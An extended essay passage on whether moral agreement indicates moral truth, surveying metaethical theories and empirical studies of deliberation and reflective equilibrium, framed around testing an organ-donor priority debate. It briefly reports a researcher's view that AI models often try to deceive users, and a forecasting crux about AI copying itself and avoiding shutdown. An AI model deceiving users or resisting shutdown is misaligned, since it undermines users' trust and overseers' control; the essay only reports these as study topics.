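For a moral realist, the 90 people's agreement may be evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. It is evidence only if it was more likely to occur if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a realist is undecided about whether priority is fair, and thinks people like these would have an 80% chance of agreeing that it is fair if it is, and a 20% chance if it is not. Their agreement should then raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. If she thinks they would have agreed either way, she should stay at 50%. So she needs some reason to think they reached their view by reliable means and did not simply copy each other.

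David Enoch defends a strong form of realism, which Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism* as the view that there are objective, irreducible moral truths, which our moral judgments represent. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch argues that almost everyone already assumes something like this. One test is to ask whether slavery would have been acceptable if everybody had approved of it. Most people say no, which suggests they don't think approval makes a practice right. Enoch accepts that this doesn't prove morality is objective, since people can be committed to something false.

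He also argues from the way people settle disputes. If two friends want to spend the afternoon differently, they can fairly toss a coin. If they disagree about which wire will set off a bomb, the one with good evidence shouldn't agree to a coin toss. Moral disputes seem more like the bomb case, since few people on either side would let a coin decide whether hospitals should reward registration. Someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes can reply that people refuse to compromise on these attitudes, but she has to explain why they are so different from a preference about how to spend an afternoon.

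### Agreement as what makes a claim true

Other philosophers think that a moral claim is true *because* people would accept it under the right conditions. Roderick Firth gave a classic version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer would know all the non-moral facts, vividly imagine everybody's experience, have no personal stake or strong emotion, and be consistent. The best argument for this view is that it fits how people correct their moral judgments, which is by looking up the facts, imagining being the other person and trying to discount their own interests.

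If ideal observers would disagree about whether to give organ donors priority, then on Firth's definition doing so would be neither right nor wrong. Michael Smith's view has a similar result, since he thinks there are no moral reasons unless all fully rational agents would converge. The 90 people in the example are not ideal observers, so their agreement is only evidence of what ideal observers would think. That evidence is stronger the more closely the conditions resembled the ideal.

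Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what follows from people's evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as judgments. Not all of them require people to agree. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes a version on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one in reflective equilibrium. On this version, a man who thinks he may treat outsiders worse is wrong if that judgment would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values. But a supporter and a critic of priority could both be right about their own reasons. Their convergence would mainly show that their values had been similar enough to begin with.

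### Agreement as coordination

Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes or plans instead of describing facts. Charles Stevenson, in "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms" (1937), pointed out that people can disagree in what they want as well as in what they believe, as when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. This explains how two doctors can agree on every fact about transplants and still have something to argue about.

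In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggests that people evolved the ability to discuss norms because it helped them coordinate what they did and felt. On such a view, if 90 people come to accept the same rule, their agreement matters because it helps them coordinate, even though there was no independent fact for them to discover. Expressivists can also consider some agreements better than others. Simon Blackburn, another expressivist, argues that people who want their attitudes to be better informed and more sensitive already have a use for the word "mistaken".

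According to relativists, moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman traces those standards to implicit bargains between people. His best evidence is that most people think it is much worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everybody gains from a ban on harm, but the rich and strong would lose from a strict duty of mutual aid. A bargain between rich and poor would therefore include a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. On Harman's view, a settled agreement about organ donors could create obligations that didn't exist before. People in another country could reach the opposite agreement without either side being mistaken.

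### The argument from disagreement

The argument that disagreement counts against moral truth is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that some people call good what others call bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known modern version in *Ethics* (1977). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he was looking for the best explanation of why moral views vary so much and why the disputes are so hard to settle. One explanation is that there are objective moral facts, which some cultures see much less clearly than others. Mackie preferred the explanation that moral views reflect different ways of life. In a passage reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, he says that people approve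 of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

Realists can reply that cultures often share basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. Mackie thought this reply only partly worked, because people often react to particular acts without deriving their reaction from a principle. He concluded that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective facts and always fail. On his view, even unanimous agreement that priority is fair would be a shared mistake, although the rule might still be useful.

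Ordinary disagreement is weak evidence against moral realism because many people who disagree are badly informed or haven't thought much about the question, so the argument usually concerns people who are better placed to judge. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. His Convergence Thesis is that moral realism is false if such disagreements exist. He adds that a single fundamental disagreement, such as one about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, wouldn't be enough.

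People who still disagree about organ donors after a long debate may only be missing a fact or an argument. The more thoroughly a tester has ruled this out, the more likely the disagreement is fundamental.

### How realists reply

Some realists, such as Derek Parfit, accept the Convergence Thesis. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He supported this by arguing that the best versions of three rival theories, Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism, lead to the same principles. But he had to revise the theories to get this result, and people who accept the same principles can still disagree about cases.

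Realists who expect convergence have to explain why people disagree now. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, criticises two explanations, including the claim that people on opposite sides share the same values. People who disagree about organ donation, for example, may all value fairness and saving lives. But they may weigh those values differently, and learning more facts might not resolve that difference.

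Other realists deny that truth requires convergence. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch (2009) dismisses some arguments from disagreement and treats others as challenges that realists can meet. Some are serious, but he thinks disagreement plays only a small part in them. A typical challenge is to explain how anyone could know moral truths, which realists would have to do even if everyone agreed. Enoch concludes in the abstract that arguments based on disagreement itself have "almost no weight" against realism.

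Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), points out that philosophers disagree as stubbornly about knowledge, free will and what exists as they do about ethics. If lasting disagreement among informed people shows that there is no fact of the matter, there are no facts about those subjects either. The argument would even undermine itself, since informed philosophers disagree about the Convergence Thesis. A critic could avoid this by explaining why ethics is different, perhaps because moral judgments are so closely tied to what people want. But then much of the argument's support would come from that explanation instead of from the disagreement.

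### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Realists have also tried to use agreement as evidence for their view. Smith argues that moral argument has ended many entrenched disputes, such as those about slavery and women's rights, and that the best explanation is that people were discovering moral truths. Hassan reports that Michael Huemer makes a similar case from the long decline in support for slavery, torture and colonisation, arguing that liberal values spread because they are correct.

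Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but lists possible causes other than discovering the truth. People may be won over by a good or attractive speaker, or be afraid to disagree with the majority. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s, people in a dark room estimated the movement of a spot of light that was actually still. Their estimates differed at first, but became more alike when they had to give them in front of the group.

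Power and money can have the same effect. Hassan mentions the special tax on non-Muslims in early Islamic states, and the wealth and political advantages that encouraged Scandinavian nobles to become Christian. Sometimes people simply want to agree, as when a football team needs everyone to wear the same colour but it hardly matters which.

Scientists can be vain and afraid of dissent too, but Hassan thinks agreement in science is better evidence because scientists mostly agree on how to settle their disputes. Two biologists who disagree can often name an experiment that would show which of them is right, but nobody has such an experiment for the moral part of the dispute about organ donors.

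Huemer's best reply is that all these causes would have to push in the same direction for centuries, in many countries and on many issues, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Hassan answers that a single non-rational cause could produce a broad pattern. Friedrich Nietzsche, for example, thought that values such as equality and compassion began with the resentment of oppressed people and spread because they protected the weak. Shaun Nichols suggests that norms survive better when they fit human emotions.

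Hassan's claim that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines the argument from history seems too strong. An argument to the best explanation fails only if some rival is about as good, and Nichols himself says there are many good stories about the origins of morality and too little historical evidence to choose between them. But Hassan is right that Smith and Huemer need that evidence too. Without a detailed history, we don't know how much of the change came from good arguments.

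Huemer also says that opponents of realism "can't have it both ways", because if a lack of convergence would count against realism, convergence must count in its favour. Hassan rejects this symmetry, but the martingale property supports part of it. If one result would lower a person's confidence in a view, the opposite result has to raise it. But the two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose she gives realism a 50% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that moral views would converge over the centuries if realism is true, and an 80% chance if it is false, because trade and conquest would make people more alike anyway. Convergence would then raise her confidence only to 53%, while a lack of convergence would lower it to 33%.

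### What natural selection would lead us to agree on

Street's "Darwinian dilemma" gives realists a reason to be wary of even the most widespread moral agreement. Nearly everyone thinks that they should look after their children, that they have a reason to survive and that they should return favours. We would expect natural selection to lead to these judgments, since creatures that attacked their young or ignored danger left few descendants. On Street's account, people inherit basic tendencies rather than whole moral beliefs. These tendencies, such as feeling that help calls for help in return, shape the beliefs people later form. She stresses that the evolutionary story is partly speculative.

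A moral realist has to explain how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, people's values could match the moral truth only by extraordinary luck. The realist can say that selection favoured people who could see moral truths. Street replies that there is a simpler biological explanation. A tendency to return favours helped people because it got them to cooperate, and it would have helped just as much whether or not there was an independent moral truth about returning them.

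This matters for organ donors because reciprocity is one of the main arguments for giving them priority. If people from every tradition came to agree that those who offer to give should receive first, a tester could explain this by a tendency to return favours that natural selection gave nearly everyone. A realist who accepts that explanation should think the agreement was likely whether or not priority is fair, so it would hardly change her confidence. She might be more impressed by agreement that the sickest stranger should come first, since it is less obvious why selection would favour that. Street would answer that any full explanation of people's values that doesn't mention moral truths, including a cultural one, causes the same trouble.

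Realists have several replies:

- Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists owe an account of how people could know moral truths. His account begins by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people to value what helped them survive, so it pushed them towards something that really is good.
- Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a claim such as that pleasure is usually good. If it is true, selection led people to a true belief by making them value pleasure. If it is false, many of their values are mistaken and realists should accept that. Either way, he argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had.
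- Another common reply, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses, is that the argument would equally undermine objective reasons for *belief*, which seems absurd. Street thinks her argument probably does extend that far.

Enoch's reply depends on a value judgment that natural selection would have given people whether or not it was true. Realists can fairly say that nobody can test all their values at once without relying on some of them. But then someone who doubts the shared starting point won't be reassured by how many people share it.

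Pain is the hardest case for Street, since almost everyone agrees that it is bad. She argues that pain is bad at least partly because creatures dislike it. If someone took a drug that made him enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself was still bad for him. A realist can accept this and say that pain is bad because of how it feels to the person who dislikes it, whatever anyone believes about its value.

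### Starting points that reflection can't repair

Moral realists may hope that reflection corrects for the ways natural selection distorted people's values. Street replies that people can only test their values against their other values, so if selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones used as the test.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath reach a related conclusion in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), without relying on evolution. Reflective equilibrium usually starts from a person's "considered judgments", the ones she makes confidently and calmly, with no obvious source of error. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to occasionally kill at random. She could apply the method without mistake, adjusting her principles and judgments until they fitted together perfectly, and her resulting beliefs would still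 be unreasonable.

Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgments must already be reasonable. But then much of the important work is finding reasonable judgments before anyone adjusts their beliefs, and reflective equilibrium doesn't explain how to do that. *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, a later paper, argues that we don't need to select the judgments in advance.

If a hundred people started from this belief about killing, they might all reach the same equilibrium, and a tester who measured only convergence would give them a perfect score. The example is also a problem for the constructivist view that Street describes, because on that view the killer would be right about her own reasons. A constructivist can reply that almost no real person has such values, or that the ideal conditions should require more than consistency. But people who disagree about organ donors may also disagree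 about which requirements to add.

### Doing without the expectation of agreement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect agreement. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They say much work on AI safety assumes it, including Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more.

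Leibo and colleagues call the axiom optional, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They also doubt that the axiom is true, because some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. For example, people may think fairness means equal shares, help according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, elections, negotiation and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI designers to ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. In practice, different communities would shape the AI systems they use, and many overlapping authorities would share control.

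For organ donors, this would mean looking for a procedure both sides can accept even if neither changes its mind. Hospitals might let an elected body choose the rule, publish its reasons and review it every few years. A debate could help by showing each side what the other can't give up.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader objects that Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where people's values already cohere and was never meant to impose agreement. Leibo and colleagues answer that somebody has to decide where values cohere, and will do so from inside a particular culture. People can't easily tell which of their own moral rules are shared across cultures and which are local, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found humanity's shared values, but it doesn't show that no such values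 exist.

Someone who keeps the axiom can also use the comparison with geometry. Mathematicians can study any consistent geometry, but which one fits a given surface is a matter of fact. Leibo and colleagues partly accept this, since they say researchers should study whether people converge instead of assuming it. The disagreements observed so far are between people who are far from ideal, so they are limited evidence about ideal reasoners.

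Managing disagreement also requires some moral judgments. Another reader worries about communities whose customs include what he regards as atrocities. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes", and defend rules against extreme acts such as war crimes as practical ways to protect coexistence. A realist will say this is the wrong reason to condemn a massacre, which would be wrong even if it made society more stable.

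Some people have recently become more confident that minds converge on moral truth. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about AI and ethics, a researcher known as Davidad says that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading AI models came to grasp a single natural concept of what is good. He suggests that models become capable partly by learning human concepts and making them more coherent. The other speaker thinks nobody has found such a concept, and says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad accepts that models often try to deceive users, so he doesn't think they act on the concept reliably. Even if every model agreed about organ donors, a tester would still have to check whether they were right, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and could share its mistakes.

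### What a tester can say on every view

A tester doesn't have to settle any of this to report that 90 out of 100 people accepted the tie-breaker, along with what they had heard and how many of them had changed their minds. She can also say that an agreement is defective if it depends on a false factual claim, such as an invented rise in the number of donors. A realist will doubt that the people who agreed were tracking the truth, an ideal-observer theorist will say they lacked the relevant facts, and even Mackie could call their agreement a poor basis for a policy. People who only want coordination should worry too, because the agreement may collapse when someone checks the figures.

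The same goes for contradictions that would keep a hospital from applying the rule. A tester can also report that the two sides now understand each other's reasons, or that they accept a procedure for choosing a rule.

Other conclusions need a philosophical assumption:

| If the tester wants to say | She has to assume something like this |
|---|---|
| "The debate led people to the right answer" | There is a right answer, and this kind of agreement is evidence of it or helps to make it true |
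| "The ten who still disagree are mistaken" | The truth doesn't depend on each person's own values, and the majority is probably right about it |
| "Informed people still disagree, so there is no right answer" | The disagreement is fundamental, and moral truth requires convergence |
| "The debate failed because people still disagree" | Agreement was the goal, or good reasoning would have produced it |

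She can also make one of these assumptions unknowingly when she chooses a score. If she ranks two forms of debate by how much agreement each produces, she treats agreement as either the goal or a sign of truth. Suppose one form produces 90% agreement because the debaters never mention patients whom registration campaigns don't reach, and the other produces 60% because they do. A hospital that needs a rule by Friday might prefer the first form, but a realist could reasonably prefer the second, and so could a constructivist who thinks the omitted fact matters.

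## Whether argument and reflection bring moral views together

Whether argument produces moral agreement is a separate question from what that agreement would prove. Researchers have watched people argue for two minutes, for a weekend and for eight weeks. Others have compared surveys taken years apart or simulated reflection on a computer. These studies measured different kinds of convergence, so a positive result in one need not contradict a negative result in another.

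### Two minutes of discussion

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, presented moral dilemmas to 3,288 audience members at a TED event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. In one dilemma, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby so that the soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. Another concerned an abortion after 20 weeks.

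Each person privately rated the action from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and said how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per dilemma to agree on a rating. The organisers told them there was no advantage in agreeing, and groups that couldn't agree wrote an X. In Buenos Aires, people then gave a second private rating.

Opinions started far apart, with between 34% and 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the dilemma. The further apart a group's members began, the less likely they were to agree. Agreement was more common when the people at the two ends were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays", and their initial ratings had the most influence on the group's rating.

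The second private ratings show whether people had changed their minds or only gone along with the group's rating. In groups that agreed, a person at one end gave a final rating about 0.33 points higher for every extra point in the initial rating of the person at the other end. There was no such effect in groups that failed to agree, or among 98 students who rated the dilemmas twice without discussing them. So some people did change their minds, at least for the few minutes before they rated again.

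The discussions did not reliably make groups more moderate. The group's average rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41.1% of debates, moved towards it in 42.5%, and stayed the same distance from it in the rest. Movements towards the middle were larger (1.49 points against 1.11), so the net shift was about 0.2 points towards the middle.

A group can become more extreme as its members come to agree. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and all settle on 9, their disagreement disappears, but their average rises from 6.3 to 9. Another group might start at 0, 1 and 10 and settle on 1. Both groups would have converged, but the participants as a whole would still be divided. A tester who runs debates in small groups should therefore report the spread of views across all participants as well as within each group.

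People may also underestimate how often such conversations end in agreement. *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020) reports a study in which pairs discussed face to face how right or wrong something was and tried to agree. Other participants only imagined the conversation, and they expected agreement less often than the pairs reached it.

### A weekend, and an AI mediator

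In the Deliberative Polls that List and colleagues studied, a weekend of discussion brought people closer to agreeing on how to arrange the options along a scale, but not on which was best. In a later poll, held in 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues tested whether deliberation narrows the gap between two hostile groups. They brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care, and also surveyed a control group. "Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?" (2021) reports large shifts in opinion on proposals that had divided the parties. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

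The two parties started far apart and moved closer together, but it is hard to say how much of this convergence was moral. A Republican might have changed his mind because he learned something about the economic effects of deportation, or because he came to see the immigrants' interests as more important. The percentages would look the same either way. A follow-up published in 2024 found that participants and the control group voted differently about a year later. The weekend therefore had lasting effects, but the difference in voting doesn't show that the two parties' views stayed close.

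Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024). Members of a small group each write down an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning draft. The members criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

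The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions also became more alike, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points. On an evenly split question, agreement would rise by that much if four people in a hundred changed sides.

People's preference for the statements may not show that their views converged. A system that chooses statements for their likely popularity may favour ones vague enough for both sides of the organ-donor dispute to accept. A tester could check whether the two sides had agreed on a rule by asking each to apply the statement to the same ten pairs of patients. The eight-point rise in people's positions is better evidence of convergence because it concerns the original question, but it is modest.

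### Eight weeks on the risks of AI

A weekend may be too short for a difficult subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people sceptical about the dangers of AI and eleven who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were specialists.

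They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. This is a factual question, though nobody can score the answers yet.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
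| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but the discussion may have contributed little to this. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

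Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically important work.

The two groups were also much closer on the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, which includes a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. So much of the dispute was about when the harm would come and what form it would take. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that other large animals have often died out when humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical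 arguments with several steps.

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and the answers date from 2023, since when AI has advanced a great deal. Still, well-informed people who understood each other argued for eight weeks about a question of fact and hardly changed their minds. If people debating organ donors also failed to converge, a tester couldn't conclude from this that their dispute is about values or that it has no right answer.

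### Measuring what would change people's minds

As well as checking whether participants converged, the organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't.

The "value of information" of a crux is how much a person should expect its answer to change her forecast. The "value of discrimination" is the expected change in the gap between two people's forecasts once they learn the answer. A convergent crux should narrow the gap on average, and a divergent crux should widen it.

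Suppose a supporter of priority for organ donors is 80% confident that a priority rule increases donation, and a critic is 20% confident. A hospital system is about to run a trial:

| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that donation rises in the trial | 80% | 25% |
| Confidence in the rule if it rises | 90% | 50% |
| Confidence in the rule if it doesn't | 40% | 10% |

These numbers are consistent with what each believes now. The supporter's average, for example, is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. The two are 60 points apart today. They will be 40 points apart if donation rises and 30 if it doesn't, so the trial brings them closer either way.

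This works because they disagree about what the trial will find. If they both gave a rise the same probability, and neither result would change which of them is more confident, the expected gap after the trial would equal the gap today, because neither person can expect her own confidence to change on average (the martingale property). A tester who wants evidence that will settle a dispute should therefore look for results that the two sides predict differently.

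The best convergent crux in the AI project was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The two groups also tended to find different questions informative. The worried participants cared most about research on making AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI produced lethal technologies or sought power in harmful ways.

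So the two sides understood each other's arguments but didn't agree on what would settle the matter. This is partial meta-consensus, which a tester can measure even when nobody changes sides. The method is less useful for the value part of the organ-donor dispute, where no trial would be a crux, though an argument or an unfamiliar case might be.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations also rarely give up their theories. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, participants reported a change in beliefs in about 34% of the answers, no change in 24%, and something more complicated in 41%. Some said the project had shown when each side's theory held. A score that counts only people who switch sides would miss this.

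### Years and decades

Philosophers argue about ethics for a living, so a tester might hope to see their views converge over a longer period. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2009 and again in 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The figures below include everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it:

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
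| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Turn the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 68% | 63% |
| Don't turn it | 8% | 13% |

The largest group grew on one question and shrank on the other. The 2020 survey also covered a broader group of philosophers, so changes this small may be partly due to who answered. There was no obvious large shift towards agreement over eleven years of professional argument.

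Large majorities of philosophers do agree on some moral questions. In a 2020 survey, about 82% said that a first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% said that capital punishment was not. They split nearly evenly on eating animals, with 48% accepting an ordinary diet and 45% favouring vegetarianism or veganism. But a survey can't show whether argument produced the large majorities. Most of these philosophers trained in similar departments, and many may have held the same views before they studied ethics.

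In "Worldwide divergence of values" (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries' values had moved apart overall. The gap widened most on values about tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. For instance, in the earliest surveys they compared, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought it important to teach children obedience. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

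However, countries near each other became more alike. Someone who studied only one region could therefore find convergence even though views were diverging worldwide. The gap between countries can also grow when they all move in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rose from 40% to 80% in one country and from 30% to 40% in another, both would have become more tolerant, but the gap between them would have grown from 10 points to 40.

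These surveys are evidence on whether people who start with different moral views come to agree, but they are a poor test of whether argument causes that agreement. Wealth, religion, migration and politics all changed over those forty years, and most respondents had never debated the questions with anyone from another continent.

### Reflection on a computer

No study of real people can follow reflection to its end, but a computer can do this for a simplified model. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built one. It starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical connections between them. A simulated person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

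score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness is higher when she keeps more of her initial commitments. The weights a, s and f add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues mostly use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

The person first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

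One of their examples uses seven abstract sentences, two of which can serve as broad principles. It is easier to follow with some content about organ donors. Let one principle be strict reciprocity (organs go first to people who offered theirs) and the other be need (organs go to the sickest):

| Judgment | Reciprocity implies | Need implies |
|---|---|---|
| A registered donor should win a tie | Yes | Nothing |
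| A registered donor should go ahead of a slightly sicker adult who never registered | Yes | No |
| Nobody should be able to buy a place in the queue | Yes | Yes |
| Children, who can't register, should compete on equal terms with registered adults | No | Yes |
| Hospitals should update the queue as patients get sicker | Nothing | Yes |

Suppose someone starts by accepting all five judgments. The judgments are consistent, but neither principle implies all five. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the simulated person first adopts the equivalent of need plus a tie-breaker for registered donors, which is close to how Israel's points work, and gives up the second judgment. She then drops the tie-breaker because a theory with one principle scores better than one with two, leaving only need.

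She could equally well have ended up with reciprocity alone. The two end states have the same score, and the model chooses between the paths at random. So two people with the same starting judgments, the same facts and perfect logic can reach opposite conclusions. The result also depends on how much weight a person gives to having a simple theory. Someone who gave it less might have stopped at the tie-breaker, and the idea of reflective equilibrium doesn't specify the right weight.

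Later simulations with the same model tested how often different starting points lead to the same result. They used 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each, with two random starting points per topic. Only full equilibria counted, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

- Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one.
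- When both people on a topic had a single equilibrium, it was the same one in 27% of cases.
- The share of pairs with compatible views, meaning that one person could hold both sets without contradiction, rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it.

Reflection usually failed to bring people together by the strictest standard, but it made their views compatible much more often. Other simulations covered every possible starting point on 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only 22 different end states. Yet on every topic, each sentence was accepted in at least one end state and rejected in another, so reflection eliminated most combinations of views without settling any individual question. If real reflection works like this, it could rule out many muddled positions on organ donors and still leave defensible ones on both sides.

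Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and got more pessimistic results. Ten simulated people sort cases, each described by five yes-or-no features. Each person's rule consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, change the example, change the limit or come back to the case later.

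When the ten started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even when they started with the same rule. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because this created more conflicts that they could resolve differently. They converged well only when they shared almost everything, including the starting rule, how they resolved conflicts and the order in which they considered the cases.

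This model is stricter than the first because simulated people can't reconsider a case once they have sorted it, and because two people who differ about a single case count as having different equilibria. But its sensitivity to order is realistic, given that Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed which principles philosophers endorsed by changing the order of the cases. Nobody in either model talks to anyone else, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium do so largely because their members influence each other. If so, a tester needs to find out what kind of influence produced the agreement.

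### Will future people agree?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power in the long-term future would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Convergence is motivational only if people want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone devoted to protecting rainforests would not meet this condition if she would carry on even after learning that something else mattered more.

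They set such a high standard because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that view, people who agreed about nearly everything could still lose most of that value by getting one important question wrong.

One reason for optimism is that people already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, prosperity and freedom, and many apparent moral disputes are really about facts. Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have also improved. Advanced AI could correct people's factual mistakes, point out errors in their reasoning and show them what they would conclude after much longer reflection. Future people will probably also be far richer, and once they have everything they want for themselves, they may spend the rest of their money on doing good.

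Moorhouse and MacAskill think each of these points has some force, but not enough. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without sharing any ultimate goals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria today. But with enough technology, the first might want to fill the world with constantly blissful beings with hardly any preferences, and the second might find that world nearly worthless.

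Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated people spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and developers might train future digital minds never to complain.

On wealth, Forethought points to today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would bring in $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. As for AI advice, people may choose advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore conclusions they dislike.

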